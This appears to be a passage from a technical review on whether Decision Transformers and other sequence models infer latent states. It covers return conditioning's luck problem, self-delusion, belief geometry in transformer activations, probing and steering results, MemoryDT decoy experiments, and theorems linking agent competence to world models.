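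A transformer can learn to estimate expected return if it is trained to predict returns. Chen and colleagues modified their model to output returns as well as actions in a task called Key-to-Door, where the agent earns a reward at a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. The model updated its predicted chance of success as events unfolded, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. The standard Decision Transformer isn't trained to predict returns. To learn whether it computes anything similar, researchers have to examine its internals, as they have done with a small Decision Transformer called MemoryDT.

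### The luck problem

Suppose a log contains 1,000 episodes of one decision each. In 500 of them the agent took a safe action that paid 5. In the other 500 it took a gamble, which paid 10 in 50 episodes and nothing in 450. A user who wants the best possible result asks for 10. The formula gives

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid R = 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

The model always gambles and gets an average return of 1, when it could have got 5. It was trained to predict which action came before a return of 10, and it does so correctly, since every logged agent that got 10 had gambled. More data therefore wouldn't help the user, who wanted the action with the highest average return.

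Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested a similar task with one safe action that always gave a reward of 1 and two gambles with negative average rewards. A return-conditioned model averaged −0.02 at best, while CQL reached the maximum of 1. They note that this weakness doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks because Atari games and simulated robots are close to deterministic.

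Under partial observability, returns can depend on luck even when the environment is deterministic. In the tank example, suppose the robot has one decision left. Waiting gives a reward of 1 if the tank is full and 0 if it is empty, while pumping gives 0.95 either way. Based on the gauge readings, the robot's belief that the tank is full is 0.50, and the logged robots waited half the time. A return of 1 occurs only in episodes where the robot waited and the tank was full. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore waits, and gets an average return of 0.50 instead of 0.95. Both actions have deterministic effects, so the only uncertainty is whether the tank is full. Conditioning on a return of 1 affects the model's choice in the same way as evidence that the tank is full.

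In both examples, a lower target would have worked. Asking for 5 selects the safe action, and asking for 0.95 selects the pump. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that sometimes no target works. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but the logged agents took it in only 10% of episodes, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and they took it in the other 90%. Each action then accounts for half of all successes. A model asked for success therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds half the time, which is better than the logged agents' 18% but far below the good action's 90%. Asking for failure, the only other possible target, lowers the success rate further.

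### When return conditioning is sound

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy earns nearly what the user asks for under three conditions.

- The requested return occurs in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the logged episodes, from every starting state.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that each action in each state has one fixed outcome except with probability at most $\epsilon$.
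- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

For an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is then at most

$$\epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

The policy is optimal if $\epsilon = 0$, the user asks for the best achievable return, and the log contains episodes that achieve it. For the gamble, rescaling the payments to lie between 0 and 1 gives $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The bound is then 2.2, which is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

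The starting state can be random, because the policy can respond to whatever it sees at the start. But if part of the starting state is hidden, the outcome of waiting is random from the robot's point of view, and the second condition fails. A task with a permanently hidden tank may therefore not satisfy all three conditions. A maze that only tests memory can satisfy them, because the cue was visible at the start and the policy only has to remember it.

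Paster and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if learning that an episode had this outcome would not change the probability of anything the environment did during the episode. The gamble violates this condition because it succeeds 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time in episodes with a return of 10.

Even in a deterministic environment, the log may contain too few episodes with high returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which the model prefers the good first action only if the user asks for a very high return. Fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ logged episodes of $H$ steps reaches that return, which for 20 steps is fewer than one in ten billion. Return conditioning needs whole episodes that went well, whereas value learning can use single steps from many different episodes.

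Value learning can also combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose some logged robots started in the west wing, crossed a hall and left by a poor exit, while others started in the east wing, crossed the same hall and left by a good one. Q-learning over positions assigns the hall a high value because of the good exit, so it also favours entering the hall from the west. When a Decision Transformer's history begins in the west wing, its training data contain no example of the good exit following. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as one of the Decision Transformer's weaknesses.

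Under partial observability, though, stitching is safe only if the two halls are the same. An agent that joins episodes because two halls look alike makes an aliasing error. To stitch correctly, it has to recognise when different histories lead to the same belief.

### Remedies that bring averages back

The most direct way to fix the luck problem is to change the labels. Paster and colleagues sort logged episodes into groups and replace each episode's return with its group's average. In the gambling example, every gamble would be labeled 1 and every safe action 5. A user who asked for 5 would then get the safe action, and asking for 10 would no longer make sense because no episode would have that label.

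The groups have to separate what the agent did from what happened to it. If winning and losing gambles fell into different groups, the averages would be 10 and 0 again. Paster and colleagues therefore use one network to assign groups and another to predict the environment's next state from the history and the group. The first network is trained to make the group useful for predicting the agent's actions but useless for predicting the environment's next state. Their method, ESPER, made a large difference on tasks involving chance. The table gives the best average return, with a maximum of 1.

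| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random-acting opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The tile puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Other researchers estimate the target with a second network. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes several such designs. Autotuned Decision Transformer uses learned Q-values and state values, and critic-guided versions add a value network during training. Reinformer predicts the return-to-go by expectile regression, a kind of averaging that can give more weight to high outcomes than to low ones. This weighting alone doesn't remove the effect of luck, because with enough weight on high returns, the prediction for the gambling log would still approach 10.

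ESPER and the designs with learned values restore the average return over things the agent doesn't control, which the original model left out. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* reaches a similar diagnosis from theory, tracing these failures to a mismatch between the event the model is conditioned on, such as "the return was 10", and the user's objective, which is usually a high average return.

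### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

A sequence model can also go wrong without any target return. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe an error they call self-delusion, using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

Suppose the log comes from an expert who was told which door hid the prize. The expert opened the left door in half of the episodes and the right door in the other half, and won every time. The log doesn't record what the expert was told. A model trained on it correctly learns that the expert is equally likely to open either door, so it picks one at random when it acts.

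If the model picks the left door, that choice becomes part of the history. In every logged episode where the agent chose left, the prize was on the left, so the model predicts with certainty that it will win. The true probability is one half, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

The log contains observations of someone else's actions. An expert's choice is evidence of what the expert knew. When the model chooses, it intervenes: it sets the action without that knowledge, so the action can tell it about the future but not about the past. Causal theory marks this difference by writing $do(a)$ for an action that someone sets from outside. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $o$ is what the agent observes after acting, the two updates are

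$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The correct update for the model's own actions omits the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would take action $a$ if the prize were at $\theta$. The belief update for a POMDP already omits this factor, because it accounts for an action's effects on the world and the observation but doesn't treat the action as evidence about the previous state.

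Ortega and colleagues show the effect over repeated choices with a simulated row of five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Before the first pull, each machine has a probability of 0.20 of being the best. Suppose the model pulls one and wins nothing. That should lower the machine's probability to $0.25 / (0.25 + 4 \times 0.75)$, or 0.08. If the model also counts its own choice as the choice of an expert, the probability rises to

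$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.33$$

So a failed pull makes the model more confident in the machine that just failed. In one simulated run, the model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Two of the three runs with this error settled mostly on a wrong machine, while all three runs with the corrected update explored more at first and ended on the right one.

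The error disappears when the observations reveal what the expert knew, or when the logged agents had only the history that the model has. In the second case, $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels. The error therefore doesn't occur with a log of tank robots that saw only the gauge, but it can occur with a log of engineers who could look into the tank.

Conditioning on a return can reintroduce the error even when the log is safe. Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing a target is itself an action, so treating the target as an observation gives false information about the hidden state. The tank robot made this mistake when it waited because the user had asked for a return of 1. The luck problem and self-delusion both arise because the model conditions on something that it or its user chose as if the world had produced it.

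Ortega and colleagues propose a change to training. The model samples an action and continues from there, while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, but its history contains its own action. Over many episodes, it learns that its past actions carry no information about the hidden fact. This method requires an expert who can respond to situations the model creates. With only a log, the recorded episode can't continue once the model picks a different action from the expert, and switching to another episode doesn't help because the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues left learning from logs alone as an open problem.

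They expect language models to make the same error. Once a model has written that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, that sentence would influence what the model writes next as if it came from someone who had seen the menu.

It is also unclear what a Decision Transformer uses its memory for. Reducing the context to a single step lowered its score on Breakout from 267 to 74, even though each observation already contained several recent frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the logged data comes from many policies, a longer history helps the model identify which policy produced the actions. That information is about the logged agent, not the environment, so better performance with a longer context doesn't show that the model is tracking a latent state.

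### Are past returns-to-go redundant?

A standard Decision Transformer receives a return-to-go at every step in its context. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the latest one matters. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward on the step between them, so the full sequence contains the same information as the latest return-to-go plus the past rewards. In the standard POMDP, the belief depends on observations and actions but not on rewards, so past rewards add no information about the latent state beyond what the rest of the history provides.

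The argument fails for the tank robot, because its reward carries more information about the tank than its gauge does. In a standard Decision Transformer, the return-to-go falls by 1 after every step on which the tank was full, so the model can detect one step later whether it was full. This matters for any experiment that tests whether such a model infers the latent state from its observations, because the model may have got the state from the reward instead. Wang and colleagues accept that past returns-to-go can help when rewards carry information about the state, but in such cases they would rather add the reward to the observation.

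Their alternative removes returns-to-go from the sequence and uses only the latest one, to adjust the network's output just before it predicts the action. The average score on nine sets of robot logs rose from 75.0 to 82.6, with almost half of that gain coming from one set. Redundancy in the past returns-to-go probably explains little of the improvement, because when Wang and colleagues kept the original design and only blocked attention to them, the average rose to just 75.3. How the target enters the network seems to matter more. These robot tasks are also essentially fully observed, so the results don't test a claim about beliefs. On 2048, a game with a lot of chance, all three versions scored 0.93.

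### Memory and credit assignment

A transformer keeps old observations in its context, which should help on tasks with long delays. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a long delay is hard. Memory length is how far back an agent has to look to choose its current action, and credit assignment length is how long after an action its benefit first appears. An agent may be able to remember a cue for 1,000 steps but never learn that the cue was worth looking for.

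Two mazes were used to test memory and credit assignment separately. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a corridor and gets a small penalty whenever it delays, so it only has to remember the cue. In the active version, the cue is one step behind the starting point, and going back for it brings no benefit until the last step of the episode.

Transformers solved the passive maze with delays of up to 1,500 steps, while recurrent LSTM networks began to fail at 250 steps. In the active maze, both kinds of network failed at 250. The transformer could remember for that long, as the passive maze had shown, and it was reaching the junction, so Ni and colleagues conclude that it had not learned the value of the first step. Larger transformers did better at delays of around 100 steps, but not at 250.

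These transformers were trained by ordinary value learning, not as Decision Transformers. Return conditioning handles delayed credit differently, because the return-to-go links the final result directly to the first action. In Key-to-Door, Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions, about 3% of which ended in success. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and CQL in 13.3%. Plain imitation of the successful episodes did just as well, at 95.1%, so the advantage came from knowing how each episode ended and not from the transformer. The advantage also depends on the training data containing some successes.

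Ni and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy never needs a longer memory than its value function does. The policy sometimes needs less information too. In Lambrechts and colleagues' maze, for example, a Decision Transformer trained on a perfect agent's episodes could do without tracking its position until it saw the junction, whereas a Q-network has to track its position throughout. If a probe finds less of the belief in such a Decision Transformer than in a recurrent Q-network, this may be because the Decision Transformer's task required less of it.

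### Beyond the context window

A Decision Transformer cannot access an observation once it falls out of its context. Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory*, trained one on a passive maze with a context of 90 steps. It chose the correct turn every time in a corridor of 90 steps, but its accuracy dropped to chance in longer ones. In a second task, a coloured pillar disappeared after 45 steps, and the agent had to keep collecting items of the same colour. The model collected green items whatever the pillar's colour, scoring 42 after green pillars and 7 after red ones, because the agent that generated its training data slightly preferred green. A version that passes a few memory vectors from one segment of the episode to the next scored 45 and 38.

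Later designs extend this range. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, added a small network that stores recent experience by changing its weights during the episode. Their model recalled information from 20 times further back than its context window. It also handled waiting periods of 175 steps after training on periods of about 100. They cite ELMUR, a design that carried the cue through a maze of a million steps, but that task requires only one bit of memory.

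Remembering an ordered list was harder. Waide and Lieck gave their model ten instructions to repeat after a delay, with a penalty of 1 for each mistake. When each instruction came with a numbered label that appeared again at recall, the model made no mistakes. When it received only a single signal to start, it made between five and six mistakes, compared with nine for random guessing. The model could retrieve an item from a matching cue but was poor at reconstructing the order of the items.

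An agent tracking a latent state that changes, such as a tank that can run dry, also has to replace old information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a chain of corridors, each starting with a new cue that cancels the last one. In a second task, Color-Cubes, the agent has to find a cube of a given colour. Harder versions have several cubes, some of which jump to new places while the agent is moving. The table shows each agent's success rate.

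| Task | LSTM | Transformer (GTrXL) |
|---|---|---|
| One corridor of up to 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Ten corridors of up to 10 steps | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Color-Cubes, one cube that never moves | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Color-Cubes, three cubes that can move | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM succeeded on ten corridors, so it could replace an old cue. The transformer's failure is harder to interpret, because the model did little better than chance even with one corridor, where it had no old cue to replace. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that transformers learn unreliably when rewards are rare. That would fit the transformer's perfect score on the simplest cube task, where feedback is frequent. Ni and colleagues' transformers remembered a cue for 1,500 steps, so the architecture can retain one.

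Comparing recurrent designs gives clearer evidence about replacing memories. A recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few corridor settings. A GRU did better, and an LSTM, which has a separate gate that learns when to forget, adapted best to corridors of new lengths.

Neither architecture does better on every task, and the training method matters too. In these corridors, the transformer and the LSTM both learned by trial and error with PPO. When Cherepanov and colleagues instead trained an LSTM and a GRU to predict logged actions from a target return, both scored at chance in the 90-step maze that the Decision Transformer had solved. That maze was also at least nine times longer than any single corridor in the newer test, so the longer delay may explain the difference as much as the training does.

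## What has been found inside sequence models that act or predict from histories?

A transformer could infer the latent state from the observations in its context, or it could respond to patterns in them without representing the state. Researchers have studied this question most closely in transformers that only predict the next symbol in a sequence. For these models, the experimenter can choose the process that generates the data and calculate the correct belief after any history.

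### The shape of a belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three latent states and three symbols. Each state usually produces its own symbol but sometimes produces one of the others, and the state occasionally changes. The transformer received only the symbols.

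A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The correct beliefs after all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations for each input to the correct belief, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal.

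A flexible enough map can produce a pattern from almost any data, so the paper reports several controls. Shuffling the beliefs among the histories made the fitted points collapse into the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the random starting weights are unlikely to have produced it.

In Mess3, each belief gives a different prediction for the next symbol, so a network that encoded only this prediction would show the same fractal. In the second process, RRXOR, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol prediction, so it can distinguish a network that encodes beliefs from one that encodes only that prediction. RRXOR produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, so the first bit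 doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third.

The network did distinguish such histories. Distances between its representations of the 36 possible beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves ($R^2 = 0.95$), and matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, the belief could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. A probe that reads every layer at once may combine information that the network itself never combines.

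Shai and colleagues point out that they tested whether the network represents beliefs, but not whether it updates them by anything like Bayes' rule. The processes they studied also had only three to five latent states.

### How attention assembles the belief

The exact belief update works through a history one observation at a time, while attention processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer gets around this. On Mess3, attention starts from how common each latent state is overall and adds a separate correction for each symbol so far:

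$$\Pr(s_t) + \sum_{k \le t} \big[\Pr(s_t \mid o_k) - \Pr(s_t)\big]$$

Each correction ignores all the other symbols. For the fixed tank, every "full" reading would add 0.40 to a starting value of 0.50, and every "empty" reading would subtract 0.40. This gives the right answer after "full, empty", but "full, full" gives 1.30, which isn't a probability; the correct belief is 0.99. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then adjusts these sums so that they nearly match the correct beliefs.

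The theory also predicts how quickly old symbols lose their influence. If $x$ is the chance of switching to each of the other two states, a symbol's influence is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ at every step. With $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55, and the trained network's attention weights decayed at about that rate.

When $x$ is more than one third, the factor is negative, so the same symbol counts as evidence for a state at one step and against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicts that a single attention head (one copy of the attention operation) will fail. It did, and adding a second head fixed the problem. Correctly predicting this failure is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a well-fitting probe. However, Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully explain the bending step, and their formula fitted less well when the symbols were very reliable or very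 unreliable.

### Separate beliefs about separate things

An agent that valued the water in one tank would need to represent it separately from the rest of its world. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five independent processes into a single stream with 432 different symbols and trained transformers on it. The data did not mark which part of a symbol came from which process.

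A belief over every combination of latent states would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, and the directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular. This separation was already present in the embeddings, the vectors the network looks up for each symbol before attention. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

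When noise randomly replaced some symbols, the exact beliefs about the five processes became correlated, so separate beliefs were slightly wrong. The transformers still learned the 10-dimensional representation of separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later in training. But in these processes, as in Mess3, each belief goes with a different next-symbol prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks represented anything beyond their predictions.

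*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two simulated agents that react to each other. A transformer trained on the record of both agents' actions kept a separate belief about each agent's internal state. Another experiment hid one agent's actions from the transformer. The exact belief then no longer splits into two parts, and needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks' activity also spread out, from an average of 16 dimensions to 27. So a network that represents a feature of the world separately when given the full record may not do so when part of the record is hidden.

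### Does the network use these beliefs?

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the directions a probe finds in the original Mess3 network affect the network's output. They changed the network's activity so that the probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the network's predictions changed as that belief implies. They compared an ordinary probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights, and a set of directions trained directly to steer the output.

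| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the prediction after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions trained to steer | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe read the belief most accurately, but steering with it had almost no effect. The reason lies in how linear regression sets its weights. Along each independent direction of the network's activity, the weight is

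$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \text{penalty}}$$

Suppose one direction of the network's activity has a variance of 10 and a covariance of 1 with the belief, while another has a variance and covariance of 0.0001 each. An ordinary probe, fitted without a penalty, gives them weights of 0.1 and 1, so most of its weight falls on the direction that barely varies. A penalty of 0.1 leaves the first weight almost unchanged and cuts the second to 0.001. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance held over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight, and changing the activity along it had almost no effect.

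A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which directions a network uses, even when the probe works on new data. The penalised probe shows that the belief-like activity affects the output. But Emneby and colleagues edited the activity just before the output. In Mess3 the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so the same edit would have worked even if the network had held only its next prediction at that point.

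*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes the kind of test needed to separate a belief from a prediction in general-purpose language models. It reports that edits that changed the belief but left the next-symbol prediction the same had a distinctive effect on the models' representations.

Ehrlich and colleagues made a more selective edit, replacing only the part of the network's activity that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct one for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its output from the belief rather than memorising cases. The method did not work on every process they tried, and all the networks were small.

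### Beliefs or windows of recent observations?

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models given a long sequence from an unfamiliar process track the process's latent state or rely on statistics of recent symbols. They probed a 1.7-billion-parameter model for both and edited its activity accordingly.

The correct belief was easy to decode, but in some early layers, replacing the network's entire activity at the latest position did not shift its prediction, probably because later layers could still look up the earlier symbols. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also decodable, but no edit worked.

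Edits based on a weighted sum of the last few symbols had the strongest effects across different processes. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the best prediction from a limited window, even where a longer memory would help. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process and found that its weights almost exactly matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

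This account overlaps with the work on belief geometry, although the two seem to contradict each other. A linear window predictor sums contributions from recent symbols, each depending on which symbol it was and how long ago it appeared. Piotrowski and colleagues' formula for attention has the same form. For a tank that can run dry, we could correctly describe such a sum as either a rough belief about the water or a statistic of the readings. The accounts differ in that Piotrowski and colleagues found a further step that brings the sum close to the exact belief, while Dai and colleagues could explain their small network's output without one.

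*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claiming that a network represents certain states. Those states should follow the right transitions on new data, and editing each one should have the specific effect it implies.

Testing whether models trained on ordinary text represent beliefs of this kind is harder still, because nobody knows the correct latent states. Levinson (2026, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the triangle above and selected 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did, while none of the three comparison groups built from random features showed this advantage. But steering worked about as well with the random groups as with most of the candidates. Only one candidate, which seemed to track whether the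 text was in the first, second or third person, did well on both tests. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### MemoryDT and the object it has to match

Unlike these models, the Decision Transformer that Bloom and Bailey (2023) studied in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* chooses actions to reach a goal. It has just over a million parameters and learned from recordings of an agent that could already solve a simple memory task.

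The agent starts next to a key or a ball, which serves as the instruction. It walks four steps along a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and has to turn towards the object that matches the instruction. On the best route, it sees the instruction only at the start. Changing either the instruction or the layout of the two targets reverses the correct turn.

The agent sees a grid of seven by seven cells, with itself at the middle of the bottom row. The model has a separate learned embedding, a list of 256 numbers, for each item that can appear in each cell, such as "key at (2,6)" or "ball at (0,5)". (The numbers give the column and row, counted from zero at the top left.) An observation is the sum of the embeddings of everything in view:

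$$O_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{items in view}} e_i$$

A key has a separate embedding for each cell in which it appears, so no single embedding represents "the instruction is a key". The instruction appears at (2,6) from the starting position, at (4,2) or (4,3) when the agent looks back along the corridor, and at (0,5) if it turns early. The embeddings for these positions are initially unrelated, and each is distinct from the embedding for a ball in the same cell.

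The embeddings became related to each other during training. Bloom and Bailey took the embeddings for keys and balls in the cells where the instruction can appear, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which they differed most. Two directions accounted for 85% of the variation. The first, which accounted for 60%, separated keys from balls regardless of viewing position, with the two often at similar distances on opposite sides of the middle. The second was hard to interpret.

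For the targets, however, the model had one direction for their layout as seen from the start and another for the same layout as seen from the end of the corridor, with only a faint sign of a shared direction. So it had learned to treat different views of the instruction as equivalent, but had hardly begun to do so for the targets.

### Decoys and direct edits

If the first direction encodes the instruction, a researcher should be able to use it to mislead the model. Suppose each key adds 1 along this direction and each ball subtracts 1. We can then predict the effect of adding decoy objects to the first observation by summing their contributions. The table shows the predictions when the true instruction is a key.

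| First observation | Sum | Predicted share of a true flip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key (unchanged) | +1 | 0 | 0 by definition |
| Ball in place of the key (true flip) | −1 | 1 | 1 by definition |
| Key and one decoy ball | 0 | 0.5 | about half in some cases, almost nothing in others |
| Key and two decoy balls | −1 | 1 | mostly 0.80 to 0.90, at best 0.92 |

Bloom and Bailey let the episode run to the junction and compared the model's scores for turning left and right. If $D$ is the difference between the two scores, the share of the effect that a decoy restores is

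$$\frac{D_{\text{decoy}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{flipped}} - D_{\text{original}}}$$

One study tested eight combinations of instruction, target layout and requested return. Two decoys worked almost as well as changing the instruction. The decoys were probably slightly less effective because they shifted the observation less far along the instruction direction than changing the instruction did.

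Bloom and Bailey then changed only the strength of the instruction direction in the first observation, without altering the objects. The left-right preference responded much as it had to the decoys, which suggests that the decoys work mainly through this direction. The decoys also worked on a second model with a slightly different architecture, trained on the same recordings. In that model, two decoys sometimes had a larger effect than a true flip.

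Single decoys were much less predictable. In one case where the instruction was a ball, a decoy key at (0,5) restored 0.43 of the effect, while one at (4,2) restored 0.03. The second model showed the same imbalance in the same case. If the effect came only from adding equal contributions, the two decoys should have restored equal amounts.

Changing the instruction direction did not always change the action either. With one of the two target layouts and a high requested return, the model preferred the same turn whichever way the direction pointed. Bloom and Bailey conclude that it had not fully learned the matching rule. The share of the effect restored can't show this failure because it measures how far the scores moved, not whether the preferred turn changed.

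The requested return also affected how the model used the instruction. The model mostly turned towards the matching object when asked for the highest return, and towards the other object when asked for a return of 0. The instruction direction therefore carries information about the episode rather than a preference for keys or balls.

### Does MemoryDT represent a fact about the episode?

We can read these results in two ways. The first is that the model has learned to represent something about its world. The instruction, a key or a ball, holds for the whole episode and can appear in different cells. The model treats views of the same instruction alike, and its later action depends on the result. It also can't have learned the instruction from past rewards, as a Decision Transformer in the tank example could, because the only reward comes at the end.

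The second reading is that the model only adds up items in its observation. Each episode has one instruction object, so the agent could never see a key in the instruction cell beside it and two balls in the other instruction cells. Given this impossible observation, the model responded much as if the instruction were a ball, whereas a person who knew the task would notice that something was wrong.

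The decoys don't show which interpretation is right. If each item were an independent, noisy report about the instruction, as gauge readings are about the tank, adding up the items would be correct, and two reports of a ball should outweigh one report of a key. In the real task, that combination has probability zero, so the belief update is undefined, and training never penalised the model for any response to it. The model may well represent the true instruction in every observation the task can produce, while using a rule that fails on others.

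The experiment also provides little evidence about inference over time. Bloom and Bailey found the direction in the input embeddings, which don't depend on what happened earlier in the episode. This finding shows that the model abstracts across views, much as the factored transformers separated five processes in their embeddings. The model has to remember the instruction until it reaches the junction, but it never has to weigh one uncertain observation against another, because a single look at the object is enough to identify the instruction.

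### Swapping the memories of robots

More recent experiments have altered the memories of larger agents that control robots. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) replaced a robot policy's stored history with one from an episode that had the opposite target, while keeping the current input the same. The robot's later behaviour shifted towards that opposite target. In another test, restoring the correct memory after a deliberate fault made the robot succeed again.

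A change in the next action is not enough to show that a memory guides behaviour. In one constructed situation, a policy's output changed slightly with its history, but none of the 96 outcomes clearly favoured either target. An ambiguous next action also doesn't show that a robot ignores its memory, because the robot may commit to a target only later.

*MemJev* (2026) did a similar swap on an agent with a recurrent visual memory, replacing its memory with one from the same point in a different episode of the same task. The success rate over 800 test episodes fell to 36.6%. In a separate comparison, a version trained with recurrent memory succeeded 57.3% of the time, and one that saw only the last eight frames succeeded 38.2% of the time.

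Swapping a robot's whole memory can show that the robot relies on what it remembers, but not which remembered feature matters, because the swap changes everything in the memory, including the target, the robot's progress and incidental details of the scene. Editing MemoryDT along a single direction is more specific, though MemoryDT is a much simpler agent.

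## Does competence force an agent to represent the latent state?

The experiments on MemoryDT and on robots' memories show what particular trained networks do, but another network might solve the same task differently. A theorem could cover every design by proving that any agent able to do certain tasks must carry certain information. The classical result on belief states proves that a belief is enough for acting well, but not that an agent needs one. Since 2025, several researchers have proved that competence at certain tasks does require certain knowledge.

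### Reading transition probabilities off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that sees the whole state of its world and is given a goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher on the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals. The agent is competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The paper assumes the world has finitely many states, fixed rules, and a route from every state to every other.

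For $n$ greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P = 0.7$, $\delta = 0.1$ and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its first action. Suppose the tank robot can see into its tank, and we want to know how often its pump succeeds in filling an empty tank. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It first presses a left or right button, then pumps an empty tank ten times. If it pressed left, it succeeds if the pump works at most $r$ times. If it pressed right, it succeeds if the pump works more than $r$ times. Once it has pressed a button, only the pump's reliability affects its chance of success. If the pump works 70%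 of the time, the chances of success are as follows.

| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A robot that chooses well switches from right to left between $r = 6$ and $r = 7$. It would switch there only if the pump's success rate were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so its choices reveal the rate to within that range. More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch in slightly the wrong place, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

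Because the procedure uses only the agent's choices, it avoids the doubt about whether a model of the world is in the agent or in the probe, as Richens and colleagues point out. But the goals in the proof are close to direct questions about $P$. An agent that can correctly judge whether "at most six" is likelier than "more than six", and do the same for every other number, must contain $P$ in some form. The theorem is more informative about agents that are competent at such a range of goals than about an agent that does one job well.

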